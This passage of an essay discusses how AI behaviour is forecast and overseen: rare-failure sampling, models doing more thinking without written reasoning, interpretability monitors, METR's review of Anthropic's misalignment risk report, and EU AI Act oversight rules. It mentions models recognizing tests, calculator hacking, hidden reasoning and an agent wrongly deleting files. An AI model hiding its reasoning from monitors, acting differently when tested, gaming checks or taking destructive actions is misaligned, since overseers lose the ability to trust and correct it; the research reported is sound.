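OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Extreme-value forecasts might help with such failures, but only if the sample contains conversations that come close to causing them.

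### Reading what nobody imagined

All these methods predict only what a person has thought to ask about. Overseers can learn of a plan that none of them would have imagined only by observing it. Many systems write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer who reads it in time may recognize such a plan and stop the agent before it acts.

How well this works depends on how much of its reasoning a model writes down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* growing concern at Anthropic that models do more of their thinking internally, without revealing it in their answers or written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The replay forecasts could also become less accurate, because the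 models that check for deception often rely on the written reasoning.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a complete account of how its models work, which has proved difficult. The team has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools on its deployed models. Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

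Like a model's explanation of itself, such a translation may be convincing but wrong. An overseer can't compare it with the original, which is a long list of numbers, but can check whether it correctly predicts what the model does next.

### An outside review of one developer's evidence

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has assessed how much confidence Anthropic's methods support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is unlikely, partly because the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, severe misalignment across many situations would probably have been noticed, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from other misalignment. The report says it could be wrong if the models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, or if their abilities or tendencies change suddenly as they grow.

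Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

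Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their reasoning matters as much as their verdict because they were more confident about what the models could not do than about what the models would choose to do. Predictions based on a lack of ability stop being reliable as models improve, so a developer who relies on them needs better evidence about the models' behavior before the next large gain in capability.

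### What people still have to decide

People have to choose what to measure. The replay forecasts covered 20 kinds of behavior because researchers had listed them and written instructions for recognizing each one. An automated search can suggest additions, and would have suggested calculator hacking, but someone has to decide whether a new behavior is harmful and how much of it to tolerate. A hospital and a software company could reasonably make different decisions about the same model.

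Overseers also have to judge whether a predictor will work on new cases. They often have information about those cases that the predictor lacks, such as that the agent will have access to a payment system from Monday. OpenAI sets a good example for overseers by recording its forecasts before checking them against real use, and by comparing them with the simplest possible forecast.

Finally, people have to set limits that hold even if the forecast is wrong. Suppose a developer forecasts that an agent will wrongly delete a file twice in 100,000 actions. At 1,000 actions a day, this would happen about once every 50 days. If the forecast is too low by the same factor as the one for calculator hacking, it would happen every two or three days. With a backup of every file, either rate might be tolerable. If deletions are permanent, the overseer should probably not give the agent permission to delete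 files, however low the forecast rate is.

### What the law expects of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Under the Act, adopted in 2024, these rules were to apply to most such systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

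Nobody could comply with Article 14 if it required overseers to simulate a language model in their heads, but a person can understand a system's limitations without being able to predict each output. An overseer who knows how often a system fails, on what kinds of cases, and how far off past forecasts have been has a useful understanding. This knowledge comes from measurement, so the overseer depends on the provider to measure well and share the results.

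*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal and technology scholar Ben Green, reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what they require. Green also argued that having an overseer can make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift blame for its errors from those who chose it to the overseer. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm, then show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

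Others accept much of this criticism but draw different conclusions. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, for example by limiting their terms and having them decide in groups. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, lists what an effective overseer needs, including enough knowledge of the situation and the power to change what happens. On this view, the failures Green describes may have happened because overseers lacked the right conditions, so they don't prove that oversight can't work.

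Forecasts and monitors can supply some of the missing knowledge, but Green's demand for evidence applies to them too. An organization could test its overseers on old cases, some of which ended in serious failures, using the forecasts and records they would have had at the time. If a simple rule, such as blocking every irreversible action, would stop at least as many of the failures as the overseers do, the organization should use the rule.
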